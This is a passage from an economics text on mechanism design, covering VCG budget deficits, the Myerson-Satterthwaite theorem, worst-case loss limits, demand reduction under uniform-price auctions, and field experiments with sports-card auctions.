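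Copying a two-sided market does not remove its deficit. With two copies of the wheat market, the deficit is still 16. With three, it is 15, because traders no longer gain from owning several bids. But clearing prices still run from 11 to 12, and the loss of 1 on every unit remains, so four copies trade twenty units and lose 20. Real markets, though, grow by adding traders with new values and costs, some of which fall between 11 and 12 and narrow that range.

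### One buyer and one seller

In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that the deficit is not specific to VCG. Their theorem concerns one seller with one item and one buyer. The buyer's value and the seller's cost are private and drawn independently at random. Each is drawn from a continuous range in which every number is possible, and the two ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure beforehand whether the item should change hands.

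By the theorem, no mechanism can then trade exactly when the value exceeds the cost, satisfy voluntary participation and avoid a deficit. This is true even if honesty only has to be best on average, participation only has to be worthwhile on average given one's own value or cost, and the budget only has to balance on average.

The theorem can be proved by comparing any other mechanism with VCG. Suppose both ranges run from 0 to 1.

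1. Under VCG, if the buyer's value v exceeds the seller's cost c, the buyer pays c and the seller receives v. The market-maker loses v − c, which is the whole gain from the trade. If there is no trade, nobody pays anything. The average deficit therefore equals the average gains from trade, which are positive.
2. In any mechanism where honesty is best on average, a buyer's average profit rises with the buyer's value at a rate equal to the probability of getting the item, by the same argument that made VCG the only truthful and efficient rule. This probability is the same in all efficient mechanisms, so a buyer's average profit can differ between them only by an amount that is the same for every value. The same goes for the seller.
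3. Under VCG, a buyer with a value of 0 and a seller with a cost of 1 make nothing. Voluntary participation means that no other mechanism can give them less than nothing, so every buyer and seller must make at least as much on average as under VCG.
4. The gains from trade are the same in all efficient mechanisms. If the traders keep at least as much as they do under VCG, the market-maker must lose at least as much.

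If the ranges of possible values and costs overlap only partly, the market-maker can charge a little more. Suppose the buyer's value is between 5 and 15 and the seller's cost is between 0 and 10. When they trade, the buyer can be charged at least 5, the lowest possible value, and the seller never has to be paid more than 10, the highest possible cost. If the value is 13 and the cost is 2, the buyer pays 5, the seller receives 10 and the market-maker loses 5. The seller always receives at least what the buyer pays, and usually more, so the market-maker still loses money on average.

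If the ranges of possible buyer values and seller costs don't overlap, the problem disappears. A buyer who values the item at 10 or more and a seller whose cost is 8 or less can always trade at 9.

If the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average gain from trade and the average deficit are both 1/6. A sponsor who wanted the two to trade efficiently would have to spend, on average, as much as the trade is worth.

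### How the deficit changes as the market grows

Tatur (2001), in *Asymptotically Optimal Market Mechanisms*, shows that the theorem also holds for many buyers and sellers who each trade one unit. A small market may be able to trade efficiently without a subsidy if there are gaps in the possible values, but he proves that a large enough market cannot, provided that values and costs can fall close to the clearing price.

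One might expect the deficit to vanish in a huge market, where hardly anyone can influence the price. It approaches a fixed amount instead. The market-maker loses the gap between the lowest and highest clearing prices on each unit. In a market twice as large, roughly twice as many units trade, but twice as many values and costs crowd around the clearing price, so the gap is half as wide. The two effects cancel, and the total deficit approaches

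(number of trades) ÷ (number of values and costs per unit of price, near the clearing price)

*The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade* (Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla, 2026) expresses this limit as the clearing price divided by the sum of the elasticities of demand and supply. An elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. If both elasticities are 0.5, the deficit is about the price of one unit, whether the market trades a thousand units or a million.

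When all values and costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average deficit with n buyers and n sellers is exactly n/(4n + 2), and the average gains from trade are n times as large. The deficit grows from 1/6 for one pair to 1/5 for two and approaches 1/4 as n increases. As a share of the gains, it falls from 100% with one pair to 50% with two and 1% with a hundred.

Tatur also calculated the deficit for a less symmetrical case, with two buyers for every seller, costs between $0 and $100, and values between $0 and $120. Costs and values are more likely to fall near the middle of their ranges than near the ends. The average deficit is $18.10 with one seller and two buyers, and $20.40 with five sellers and ten buyers. The limit as the market grows is $20.77, so the formula for large markets is quite accurate even with three traders.

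These results are for traders with one unit each. Larger traders can only add to the deficit, as A and D do in the wheat market.

Tatur points out that efficient trade requires a subsidy of roughly the same size in any finite market, however large. Economists commonly simplify a large market by modelling it with infinitely many traders, which hides this deficit because everyone in the model can trade at one price without a subsidy.

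He also asks whether a government should cover the deficit. If taxes cost nothing to collect, it should, because efficient trade produces the largest total gains. But taxes usually discourage work or investment and cost money to administer. As the market grows, the cost of raising the subsidy stays about the same, while the gains lost by using a good budget-balanced mechanism instead shrink towards zero, so in a large enough market the subsidy does more harm than good.

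### Limiting the worst loss

A clearing house may care more about the largest deficit it could face than about the average. In the uniform case with one buyer and one seller, the VCG deficit averages 1/6, but it is almost 1 when the buyer's value is near 1 and the seller's cost is near 0.

How much the market-maker can even out its losses depends on what it promises the traders. If honesty must always be best and nobody may ever lose by taking part, VCG is the cheapest option in every case, and the market-maker can't shift losses from one case to another. If honesty only has to be best on average, a method based on 1970s work by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet lets the market-maker pay exactly 1/6 every time.

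Le and colleagues study a compromise in which reporting truthfully is always best, but taking part only has to be worthwhile on average, given a trader's own value or cost. The average deficit is still 1/6, but the largest deficit falls from 1 to 1/4.

Their "competitive pivot mechanism" starts from the price that would clear a market with very many buyers and sellers of this kind, which is 1/2 in the uniform case. It then adjusts the VCG payments:

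- The buyer pays an extra 1/2 − c if the seller's cost c is below 1/2, and gets a refund of 1/8 in every case.
- The seller gives up v − 1/2 if the buyer's value v is above 1/2, and gets a refund of 1/8 in every case.

The extra charge is the profit that the other trader would make at a price of 1/2, which averages 1/8. A buyer therefore pays more than under VCG when the seller's cost is unusually low and less when it is high. Truthful reporting is still the best strategy because the adjustment depends only on the other trader's report, and taking part is still worthwhile on average because the adjustment averages zero.

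| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | VCG deficit | Buyer pays | Seller receives | New deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.375 | 0.425 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The deficit can't exceed 1/4, the sum of the two refunds of 1/8, because the extra charges always cover the gain from the trade, which is what VCG loses. The two charges add up to exactly v − c when the value is above 1/2 and the cost is below it, and to at least the gain in all other cases.

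No other mechanism that meets the same conditions has a lower maximum loss. If a buyer with value v always met a seller with cost 1 − v, the average gain from trade would be 1/4 instead of 1/6, and VCG would lose 1/4 on average. Any extra charge on a trader can depend only on the other trader's report, so its average is the same however buyers and sellers are matched. That average can't be positive, or a buyer with a value of 0 would refuse to take part. The market-maker would therefore lose at least 1/4 on average with this matching, so it must lose at least that much on at least one pair.

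For other distributions, the lowest possible maximum is the average gain from trade per buyer in a very large market with equal numbers of such buyers and sellers.

The traders bear the risk that the market-maker avoids. In the third row of the table, the buyer pays 0.375 for something worth 0.30. In the fourth row, the traders each receive 0.125 without trading, but a buyer with a value of 0 who meets a seller with a cost of 0 owes 0.375 and gets nothing. The mechanism therefore works only if traders can't withdraw after hearing the result. The market-maker also has to know how values and costs are distributed, which VCG does not require. If the market-maker is wrong about the distributions, reporting honestly is still the best strategy, but some traders may prefer not to take part.

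The limit holds for every set of reports, including false ones, so a buyer and seller who collude may raise the average deficit but can't push it above 1/4.

With more traders, each trader's extra charge can depend on everyone else's reports, which gives the market-maker more ways to even out its losses but makes the best charges much harder to find. Le and colleagues solved the uniform case with two buyers and one seller, where VCG's maximum deficit is 1 and its average deficit is again 1/6. The competitive pivot mechanism reduces the maximum to 1/3, and the best possible charges reduce it to about 0.24. The formula for those charges has infinitely many kinks, which get smaller towards one corner, and Le and colleagues doubt that any real institution would want to use it.

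A simpler method comes very close, with a maximum of 1/4. For each possible price, it uses only which traders would trade at that price and finds the best charges for that simplified market. It then adds up the charges over all prices. If the numbers of buyers and sellers are both odd and all the distributions have the same median, this method achieves the lowest possible maximum. The table applies these results to the uniform case.

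| Traders on each side | Average gains from trade | Average deficit | Largest deficit under VCG | Lowest possible maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 3 | 0.28 |
| 11 | 2.63 | 0.24 | 11 | 0.28 |
| 101 | 25.13 | 0.25 | 101 | 0.26 |

VCG's largest possible deficit grows with the market, because all the buyers could have values near 1 while all the sellers have costs near 0. This is extremely unlikely with 101 traders on each side, but a market-maker that must guarantee its payments would need to plan for it. With the best charges, the market-maker would need a reserve only slightly larger than the average deficit. The difference shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n in the uniform case, and exponentially if the buyers' and sellers' medians differ.

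### Joining before the values are known

The deficit can disappear if traders commit to taking part before they learn their own values or costs. For example, two companies might sign a long-term contract to share a warehouse without knowing how much space each will need in a given month. Taking part then only has to be worthwhile "ex ante", meaning on average over all the values a trader might have.

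Jagadeesan and Tordjman showed in 2025 that a buyer and a seller can then trade efficiently, with honesty always best and never a deficit, if the buyer's median value is at least as high as the seller's median cost. Their mechanism is a variant of the competitive pivot. Le and colleagues showed that this is possible exactly when twice the average gain from trade is at least as large as the average gain per buyer in the very large market. It is also enough for the buyer's mean value to be at least as high as the seller's mean cost.

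The market-maker can charge each trader an entry fee equal to the average gain from trade. In the uniform case, two fees of 1/6 bring in 1/3. The competitive pivot never loses more than 1/4, so the market-maker always keeps at least 1/12 and could return 1/24 to each trader.

The condition can fail when trade is rarely worthwhile. Suppose the buyer's value is near 1 with probability q and otherwise near 0, and the seller's cost is near 0 with probability q and otherwise near 1. Trade is worthwhile with probability q², and the average gain is also about q². In the very large market, all the high-value buyers could be matched with low-cost sellers, for a gain of about q per buyer. The condition requires 2q² to be at least q, so it fails when q is below 1/2.

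Early commitment works only if the traders can't withdraw later. In the uniform case, even after the market-maker has returned the 1/12, a buyer who learns that its value is below 1/2 expects to lose money and would rather withdraw, as would a seller whose cost is above 1/2. This applies to half of all buyers and half of all sellers.

### Two assets and who owns them

Myerson and Satterthwaite's seller owns the only item, so any deal must leave the seller at least as well off as keeping it would. With two assets, what each person gets without a deal depends on who owns which asset. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies two people who each have private values for asset A alone, asset B alone and both together. As in the original theorem, truth-telling, participation and budget balance only have to hold on average.

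A version of VCG with constant fees tests whether efficient trade is possible without a subsidy in each case. The market-maker raises each person's fee until the type least willing to take part, given what it already owns, is just indifferent between taking part and staying out. If the fees then cover the payments on average, efficient trade without a subsidy is possible; otherwise, no mechanism can achieve it.

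| | Assets are complements | Assets are substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person owns both | impossible | possible in some cases |
| Each person owns one | possible in some cases | impossible |

If one person owns both assets and the assets are complements, they should never be split up. The pair is in effect a single item, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's argument applies.

If each person owns one of two complements, both are potential buyers of the pair, which can help the market-maker avoid a deficit. Suppose two people each own one glove, a single glove is worth nothing, and the pair is worth 10 to one person and 8 to the other. The market-maker can sell the pair to the higher bidder for the other's bid. Each person does best by bidding their true value, the person who values the pair more gets it, neither is worse off, and the market-maker keeps 8.

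The result of Delacrétaz and colleagues doesn't rule out a surplus here, even though prices for the two gloves that add up to between 8 and 10 would clear this market. They assume that each trader might have values at which it would be efficient for that trader to keep what it has. Here nobody could want to keep a single glove, so the market-maker doesn't have to pay anyone for giving one up. If single gloves were valuable too, each owner would need compensation, and the extra value of the pair would have to be large enough to cover it.

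For Leon and William, by contrast, the objects are substitutes, because each owns one and has no use for two, and each must be persuaded to give up something useful. VCG ran a deficit of 3 on their swap, and Figueroa and Skreta find that every efficient mechanism needs a subsidy in cases like this.

The remaining case is one person who owns two substitutes. Efficient trade is sometimes possible because the owner may be better off with only one, and would then need little or no payment to part with the other. This is more likely if owning both is a burden. Figueroa and Skreta allow for such burdens by not assuming that an owner can throw an unwanted asset away. Their example is patents with maintenance fees. A second unit of something like wheat would never make the owner worse off, because the owner can leave it unused.

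When the two assets are identical, efficient trade without a subsidy can be possible if each person starts with one unit, but never if one person starts with both. This is true whether the units are complements or substitutes.

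## Uniform prices and the incentive to trade less

A uniform price always balances the market-maker's budget, unlike VCG, and honest traders can't lose by taking part. But traders who can move the price may gain by trading less than they want. Economists call this demand reduction when buyers do it and supply reduction when sellers do.

### Which bid sets the price

Suppose a seller has two units, and buyers A, B and C each want one, which they value at 20, 18 and 15. A and B win, and any price from 15 to 18 clears the market. Under the last-accepted-bid rule the winners pay 18, the lowest winning bid. Under the first-rejected-bid rule they pay 15, the highest losing bid.

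If the winners pay the last accepted bid, B's own bid sets the price it pays, so B could save almost 3 by bidding just over 15. The first-rejected-bid rule, which Vickrey recommended for bidders who want one unit each, removes this incentive. Although the rule sets a lower price for the same bids, he expected it to raise as much on average when bidders know equally little about each other, because they would bid more.

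In a market with several sellers, if we again treat a seller's cost as a bid to keep its own unit, the highest losing bid and the lowest winning bid are the two ends of the range of clearing prices, 11 and 12 in the wheat market. The market-maker can commit in advance to any point in the range by choosing a number k between 0 and 1:

price = (1 − k) × lowest clearing price + k × highest clearing price

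Economists call this a k-double auction. The midpoint rule sets k at 1/2. *Price Discovery Using a Double Auction* (Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis, 2015) studies the case where k is 1, called the buyer's bid double auction, with traders who each buy or sell one unit. Only sellers who ask for less than the price sell, so a seller's own offer never sets the price they receive, and sellers who know their costs report them honestly. A buyer's bid can set the price, so buyers bid less than their values.

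Setting k at 0 protects buyers instead of sellers, and no value of k protects both. If one buyer reports a value of 20 and one seller reports a cost of 4, the price is 20 when k is 1 and 4 when k is 0. When k is between 0 and 1, both reports affect the price.

### Why a second unit changes the answer

In the auction of two units, suppose A values a second unit at 17. With honest bids of 20, 18, 17 and 15, A and B still win one unit each, but A's own bid of 17 is now the first rejected bid and sets the price. By bidding 15 or less for the second unit, A lowers the price to 15 and saves 2. A has no reason to misreport its value for the first unit, because that bid can set the price only if A wins nothing.

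This is the failure Vickrey warned of. His other method, the one behind VCG, avoids it by pricing each unit separately. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) shows that a bidder in a multi-unit Vickrey auction in effect bids in several second-price auctions at once, one for each unit it might win. Here A can buy a first unit for 15 and a second for 18. Its bid of 17 for the second unit determines only whether it buys that unit at 18, and does not affect the price of the first.

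When only one item is for sale, the first-rejected-bid rule and the Vickrey auction are the same, which helps explain why people confuse them when there are several. Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues (2014) describe in *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* how this confusion influenced the sale of US government debt. The Treasury had traditionally used pay-as-bid auctions, in which each winner pays its own bids. Milton Friedman argued for a uniform price in 1960. In 1992 the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the securities regulator wrote in a joint report that a uniform price would let bids "reflect the true nature of investor preferences".

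The Treasury began testing uniform pricing that year and adopted it for all its marketable securities in 1998. A study of the change by Malvey and Archibald cited a basic result of auction theory, by Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber, that uniform pricing raises more money, but that result concerns the sale of a single item.

### Withholding a unit in the wheat market

At the midpoint price of 11.50, seller D sells three units that cost it 4, 7 and 10 and makes a profit of 13.50. The table shows what happens if D offers fewer units while everyone else is honest.

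| Units D offers | Clearing prices | Midpoint | D's profit at the midpoint | D's profit under VCG | Gains from trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 to 12 | 11.50 | 13.50 | 20 | 49 |
| 2 | 12 to 14 | 13 | 15 | 18 | 47 |
| 1 | 14 to 15 | 14.50 | 10.50 | 11 | 40 |

By withholding its third unit, D gives up a profit of 1.50 on that unit but earns 1.50 more on each of the other two, for a net gain of 1.50. E's second unit, which costs 12, replaces D's third, which costs 10, so the gains from trade fall by 2. Buyers pay 7.50 more in total for the same five units. Of this, 2 covers the added cost and the three sellers share the other 5.50. Under VCG, D would lose 2 by withholding the unit.

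If D knew everyone's reports, it could make even more by also claiming that its second unit costs 13.99. The price would rise to almost 14, and D would make almost 17. But if A's third unit turned out to be worth 13 instead of 14, D would sell only one unit and make about 9.50, less than the 14 it would have made by only withholding its third unit.

Withholding the last unit is profitable if the resulting change in price, multiplied by the number of units still traded, is more than the profit on that unit. For D, the price change is worth 1.50 × 2 = 3 and the profit on the last unit is 1.50, so D gains by withholding it. For buyer A, who could ask for two units instead of three, the price change is worth 1 × 2 = 2 and the profit on the third unit is 2.50, so A should be honest if D is. But A's best choice changes if D withholds a unit.

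| | D offers three units | D offers two units |
|---|---|---|
| A asks for three units | price 11.50; A makes 16.50, D makes 13.50; gains 49 | price 13; A makes 12, D makes 15; gains 47 |
| A asks for two units | price 10.50; A makes 16, D makes 10.50; gains 46 | price 11.50; A makes 14, D makes 12; gains 45 |

D does better by offering two units whatever A does, and A then does better by asking for two. Both end up with less than if they had both reported honestly. The price is 11.50, the same as under honest reporting, but only four units trade, so the gain of 4 from the fifth is lost. Vickrey expected this outcome in markets with few traders.

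### Auctions that end at a price of zero

Demand reduction can be much more severe than this. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Kahn (1998), in *Multi-unit auctions with uniform prices*, study auctions in which each bidder wants two units and everyone pays the first rejected bid. In their opening example, two bidders compete for two units. Each bidder draws two random values, each equally likely to be any number in the same range, and the higher one is its value for the first unit. In equilibrium, where neither bidder can gain by changing only its own strategy, each bids its true value for a first unit and zero for a second, so each gets one unit and pays nothing.

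Ausubel and colleagues use a simpler version to show why. A bidder values both units at v, a number between 0 and 100. Its rival's value is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and the rival bids honestly for one unit and zero for the other. Suppose the bidder is considering a bid of b for its second unit and wonders whether to raise it slightly. There are two cases in which this matters:

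- The rival's bid is just above b, so the raise wins the second unit. The bidder now makes v − b on two units instead of one.
- The rival's bid is well above b. The bidder still wins one unit, but its own second bid is the price, so it pays more.

The chance of the first case, for each 1 added to the bid, is 1/100. The chance of the second is (100 − b)/100. The expected gain for each 1 added is therefore

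(v − b)/100 − (100 − b)/100 = −(100 − v)/100

This is negative for every value below 100, so the bidder should lower its second bid to zero. Each bidder then wins one unit, even though one of them values both units more than the other does. The average value created is 100 instead of the possible 133.33, and the seller gets nothing instead of an average of 66.67.

This auction also has an equilibrium in which both bidders bid their true values for both units. The bidder with the higher value then wins both, and the loser's bid sets the price. But this equilibrium disappears if the second unit is worth even slightly less than the first, because a bidder may then win one unit while its own second bid sets the price. Ausubel and colleagues show that the zero-price outcome is then the only symmetric equilibrium in which bids rise with values.

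Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Kahn find that a sensible bidder in a uniform-price auction always bids its true value for a first unit and never more than its true value for a second. Under mild conditions, everyone who wants a second unit bids less than it is worth to them. Everyone can bid exactly zero for a second unit only if there are at least as many bidders as units. Otherwise someone must win a second unit, and bidders at zero would gain by slightly outbidding each other. When two units are for sale, zero bids for the second are an equilibrium whenever high values for a first unit are at least as common as low ones. With more units, their condition for zero bids is harder to meet.

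### Uniform pricing compared with pay-as-bid

Ausubel and colleagues also study bidders with a constant value for each unit up to some limit. Suppose a seller has 100 tonnes of wheat and each bidder wants up to 30. An efficient auction would give 30 tonnes each to the three bidders with the highest values and the remaining 10 to the fourth. If they all bid their values for every tonne, the first rejected bid, which sets the price, is the fourth bidder's own bid for the 20 tonnes it doesn't get. It can lower the price of its 10 tonnes by bidding less for the other 20. Since any bidder might turn out to be the fourth, they all bid less for later tonnes than for earlier ones, and some of the wheat doesn't go to the bidders who value it most.

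If each bidder wanted up to 25 tonnes, four bidders would get all they wanted, and the fifth would get nothing and set the price. Bidders could then bid honestly, as if each 25-tonne lot were a single unit. Ausubel and colleagues prove that an efficient equilibrium exists only in cases like this, where everyone has the same limit, the limit divides the supply exactly, and bidders would value the good alike if they had the same information.

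Pay-as-bid auctions avoid this problem, because a lower bid for later tonnes doesn't make the earlier ones cheaper. Bidders still bid less than their values, since they would otherwise make no profit. But if each bidder values every tonne equally up to the same limit, and bidders' values come from the same distribution, they all lower their bids by the same rule. The bidders with the highest values then win, and the outcome is efficient. If the distributions differ, bidders with the same value may bid different amounts, so a bidder with a lower value can win tonnes over one with a higher value.

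The table gives the seller's average revenue in three examples with two units and two bidders, each of whom values both units equally. The honest equilibrium of the uniform-price auction gives the same revenue as the Vickrey auction.

| Ranges of the two bidders' values | Pay-as-bid | Uniform price, honest bids | Uniform price, zero second bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 and 0 to 100 | 66.67 | 66.67 | 0 |
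| 0 to 66.67 and 0 to 133.33 | 61.19 | 55.56 | 0 |
| 0 to 80 and 40 to 80 | 61.99 | 73.33 | 0 |

Ausubel and colleagues prove that neither uniform pricing nor pay-as-bid is always better for revenue or for efficiency. In the symmetric cases they study, pay-as-bid does at least as well as uniform pricing on both. A survey they cite found that 24 of 48 countries used pay-as-bid auctions to sell government debt, 9 used uniform pricing and another 9 used both.

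They also study bidders whose marginal values fall steadily. The bidders all have the same values, which they know but the seller doesn't, and nobody knows in advance how much will be for sale. With n bidders, where n is more than two, the only equilibrium with straight-line bids in the uniform-price auction is

bid for the qth unit = v − (n − 1)/(n − 2) × slope × q

where v is the value at a quantity of zero and the slope is how much the marginal value falls with each unit. The true marginal value is v − slope × q, so the bids fall faster than the values. Suppose v is 20, the slope is 1 and there turn out to be 4 tonnes for each bidder. An honest bidder would offer 16 for the last tonne.

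| Number of bidders | Uniform price | Average price under VCG |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.33 |
| 6 | 15 | 15.60 |
| 12 | 15.60 | 15.82 |
| 102 | 15.96 | 15.98 |

VCG raises more revenue than uniform pricing in every row, although it gives each bidder a discount on its earlier tonnes. Ausubel and colleagues prove that this always holds in their model, and that pay-as-bid raises even more on average. Its revenue is less predictable, however, so with enough bidders a cautious seller would prefer uniform pricing. All three auctions divide the wheat efficiently here because the bidders are identical. When bidders' values differ and are private, those with high values want more units and so reduce their bids by more under uniform pricing, which leaves too much of the wheat with the other bidders.

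### Why the incentive fades in large markets

Suppose m buyers and m sellers can each trade one unit at a clearing price. A buyer who bids slightly less than its value saves money only if its bid affects the price. In those cases, though, another bid or offer may be just below, and a buyer who drops below it loses the unit. The gaps between neighbouring bids shrink in proportion to 1/m as the market grows, so lowering a bid by a given amount becomes more likely to lose the unit. A buyer therefore understates its value by about the size of one gap.

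Such small lies waste little of the gains from trade. They prevent only trades whose gain would have been less than about 1/m. The number of these missed trades stays roughly constant as the market grows, because there are more traders but the lies are smaller. The total loss therefore falls in proportion to 1/m while the total gains rise in proportion to m, so the share of the gains lost falls in proportion to 1/m².

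Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, prove upper bounds that hold in every equilibrium. With ten times as many traders, the bound on how far anyone misreports is a tenth as large, and the bound on the share of the gains from trade that is lost is a hundredth as large. If an agency fixed the price in advance, as Lerner proposed, the share lost would shrink only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of traders.

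Their traders' values and costs are independent, so a trader learns nothing about the others from its own value. Satterthwaite and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, traders start with no idea where the price will be, as when a stock exchange reopens after a halt. A trader with a high value infers that others probably have high values too. Each buyer understates its value by the same amount, whatever that value is, and the same two rates hold. They prove this for traders who know their own values. For traders who have only a rough estimate of their values, they rely on computed examples with 2 to 16 traders on each side.

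They also ask how accurately the price reflects what the good is worth in the market as a whole. Chance variation in who turns up causes an error proportional to 1/√m, and strategic bidding adds one proportional to only 1/m. In all but the smallest markets, then, most of the error comes from chance variation.

Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2013), in *Optimality versus Practicality in Market Design*, report that the gains lost to strategic bidding in a uniform-price market can be negligible with only 8 or 16 traders on each side. They compare this market with an efficient mechanism, which is possible when values are correlated because the market-maker can check each trader's report against the others. The mechanism's payments depend on what traders believe about each other, which a market-maker seldom knows. Buyers who fail to trade may also owe money. As the market grows, their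 expected total losses increase without limit, and so does the largest subsidy the mechanism might need.

Satterthwaite and Williams, in *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism*, compare the uniform price with every mechanism that balances the budget on average, makes honesty best on average and leaves traders willing to take part given their own values. In the worst case, none of them reduces the share of lost gains at a faster rate as the market grows. (Some balanced mechanisms are also fully truthful, and a later section describes them.)

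Traders who want several units are harder to analyse, but the results are similar. Swinkels (2001), in *Efficiency of Large Private Value Auctions*, shows that uniform-price and pay-as-bid auctions with such bidders are generally inefficient but come arbitrarily close to efficiency as they grow. Cripps and Swinkels (2006), in *Efficiency of large double auctions*, prove that with many buyers and sellers the inefficiency shrinks almost as fast as 1/n², where n is the size of the market. Traders may own or want several units, their values may be correlated, and some may not turn up. The result holds for all nontrivial equilibria and requires only "a little independence" between traders' values. But as Satterthwaite and colleagues point out, the paper has no worked examples, so we can't tell from it how many traders are enough for near-efficiency.

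A large market can still be inefficient if everyone knows exactly how much others will demand. Suppose a seller offers 1,000 units to 1,000 bidders. Half of them value a first unit at 20 and a second at 18, and the other half value only one unit, at 10. If everyone bids their true value for one unit and zero for a second, every unit sells for zero, and a high-value bidder makes a profit of 20. That bidder could win a second unit by outbidding a low-value bidder, but the losing bid of 10 would then set the price for both units, reducing the profit to 38 − 20 = 18. So nobody bids for a second unit, and the units are worth 15,000 to their owners instead of a possible 19,000. With a million bidders and a million units, the same share would be lost.

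This equilibrium breaks down if some bidders may not turn up. If each has a one-in-ten chance of staying away, about 100 units are left over, and it becomes worth bidding for a second unit. Many bidders then make second bids, so any one of them is unlikely to set the price. *The Price of Anarchy in Large Games* (2015) proves that if every bidder fails to arrive with some fixed probability, uniform-price auctions approach full efficiency, and the share of value lost falls at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of bidders. This holds even if the seller auctions several different goods at once. Uncertainty about the supply can instead leave a fixed share of the value lost however many bidders there are.

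### When the Vickrey auction can be less efficient

The case for VCG assumes that how much money a trader has doesn't affect what a unit is worth to them. *Overbidding and Inefficiencies in Multi-unit Vickrey Auctions for Normal Goods* (Baisa, 2015) studies bidders who want more units when they have more money. They may have a budget, pay higher interest the more they borrow, or be more willing to take risks when they are richer.

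Suppose such a bidder would buy three units at 11 each. In a Vickrey auction it might pay 9, 10 and 11, which is like paying 11 for each and getting 3 back. With the extra 3, it may want a fourth unit that it would have refused at a uniform price. Baisa proves that in a Vickrey auction a bidder should report its demand for the first unit honestly, should never understate its demand for later units, and may gain by overstating it. In a uniform-price auction, bidders also report their demand for the first unit honestly, but they never overstate their demand for the rest. Uniform pricing therefore spreads the units among at least as many winners as a Vickrey auction does.

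In Baisa's example, two units are for sale and bidder 1 has 100 to spend. Its satisfaction is 2 for each unit it buys plus the square root of the money it has left, so it would buy both units at any price up to 29.50 each. Its rival, whose values don't depend on money, values a first unit at 30 and a second at either 20 or 30, with equal probability. Under the Vickrey rule, bidder 1 pays 20 or 30 for its first unit and 30 for its second. It wants the second unit if the first costs 20, but not if the first costs 30. It has to bid before it knows the price of the first, and the possible gain outweighs the possible loss, so it bids at least 30 for the second unit and always wins both. Half the time, it would rather have bought only one unit for 30, and the rival would have been willing to buy the other at that price.

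With a uniform price, each bidder wins one unit and pays nothing. This outcome is inefficient, although Baisa counts it as efficient. Bidder 1 still has all its money, so it would now pay up to 36 for the rival's unit, which the rival values at 30.

A slightly larger example does support Baisa's conclusion. Three units are for sale, and the same bidder 1 faces three rivals who want one unit each. One rival values a unit at 32 and the other two value it at 10, but one of these two takes part only half the time.

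| | Vickrey auction | Uniform price |
|---|---|---|
| Units bidder 1 wins | 3 | 2 |
| What it pays if the uncertain rival stays away | 0 + 10 + 32 = 42 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| What it pays if the uncertain rival turns up | 10 + 10 + 32 = 52 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Outcome | inefficient if the uncertain rival turns up | always efficient |

In the Vickrey auction, bidder 1 is better off with the third unit if the uncertain rival stays away and slightly worse off if that rival turns up. It gains on average, so it bids more than 32. After paying 52, it would sell a unit for 31.71, which is less than the 32 the unit is worth to the first rival. In the uniform-price auction, bidder 1 pays 20 for two units and would pay at most 31.78 for a third, so the first rival should keep that unit.

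Uniform pricing gives bidders a reason to reduce demand whether or not money affects demand, so Baisa's result doesn't make it better in general. Which auction is more efficient depends on how strongly money affects demand and how much bidders can move the price. Baisa adds that both auctions become approximately efficient when there are many bidders and many units.

Vickrey considered a uniform-price auction in which each bidder names a quantity and a single price per unit. He objected that bidders would name their average value for the whole quantity. Buyer A in the wheat market, for example, would offer 17 a unit for three units, and the market-maker would not learn that the third was worth only 14 to A. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (2026) gives a bound on the resulting loss. If bidders never bid more than their values, the average equilibrium outcome is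 worth at least 1/2.188, or about 46%, of the best possible allocation, counting each bidder's value only up to its budget. Budgets do not worsen this bound, but they do worsen the corresponding bound for auctions in which winners pay their own bids.

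## What experiments and real markets show

In theory, people who want several units should understate the value of the later ones when everyone pays a uniform price, which is called demand reduction, and bid honestly under VCG. Economists have tested both predictions with card collectors, dealers and students, usually in auctions with one seller, where VCG is called the Vickrey auction. Nearly all of these tests find demand reduction, though seldom as much as the theory implies. They find honest bidding under Vickrey rules less consistently, and what bidders see during the auction can matter as much as the pricing rule.

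### Selling sports cards

List and Lucking-Reiley (2000), in *Demand reduction in multiunit auctions*, ran 164 auctions at a sports-card show in Orlando, Florida, in June 1998. Each auction had two identical cards and two bidders, who each bid separately for a first and a second card. In half the auctions the winners paid the highest losing bid, and in the other half they paid Vickrey prices. Some cards had a catalogue value of $70 and others $3. Some bidders were professional dealers, and nobody took part twice. Before bidding, all participants worked out the prices in a practice example, and the experimenter checked their answers.

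The table gives the averages for the $70 cards. Dealers and other visitors bid on different cards.

| | Visitors, Vickrey | Visitors, uniform price | Dealers, Vickrey | Dealers, uniform price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid for a first card | $51.82 | $62.35 | $49.60 | $62.67 |
| Bid for a second card | $28.82 | $16.62 | $41.77 | $30.60 |
| Auctions where each bidder won one card | 55.9% | 85.3% | 23.3% | 86.7% |
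| Revenue from both cards | $51.06 | $48.71 | $72.87 | $76.13 |

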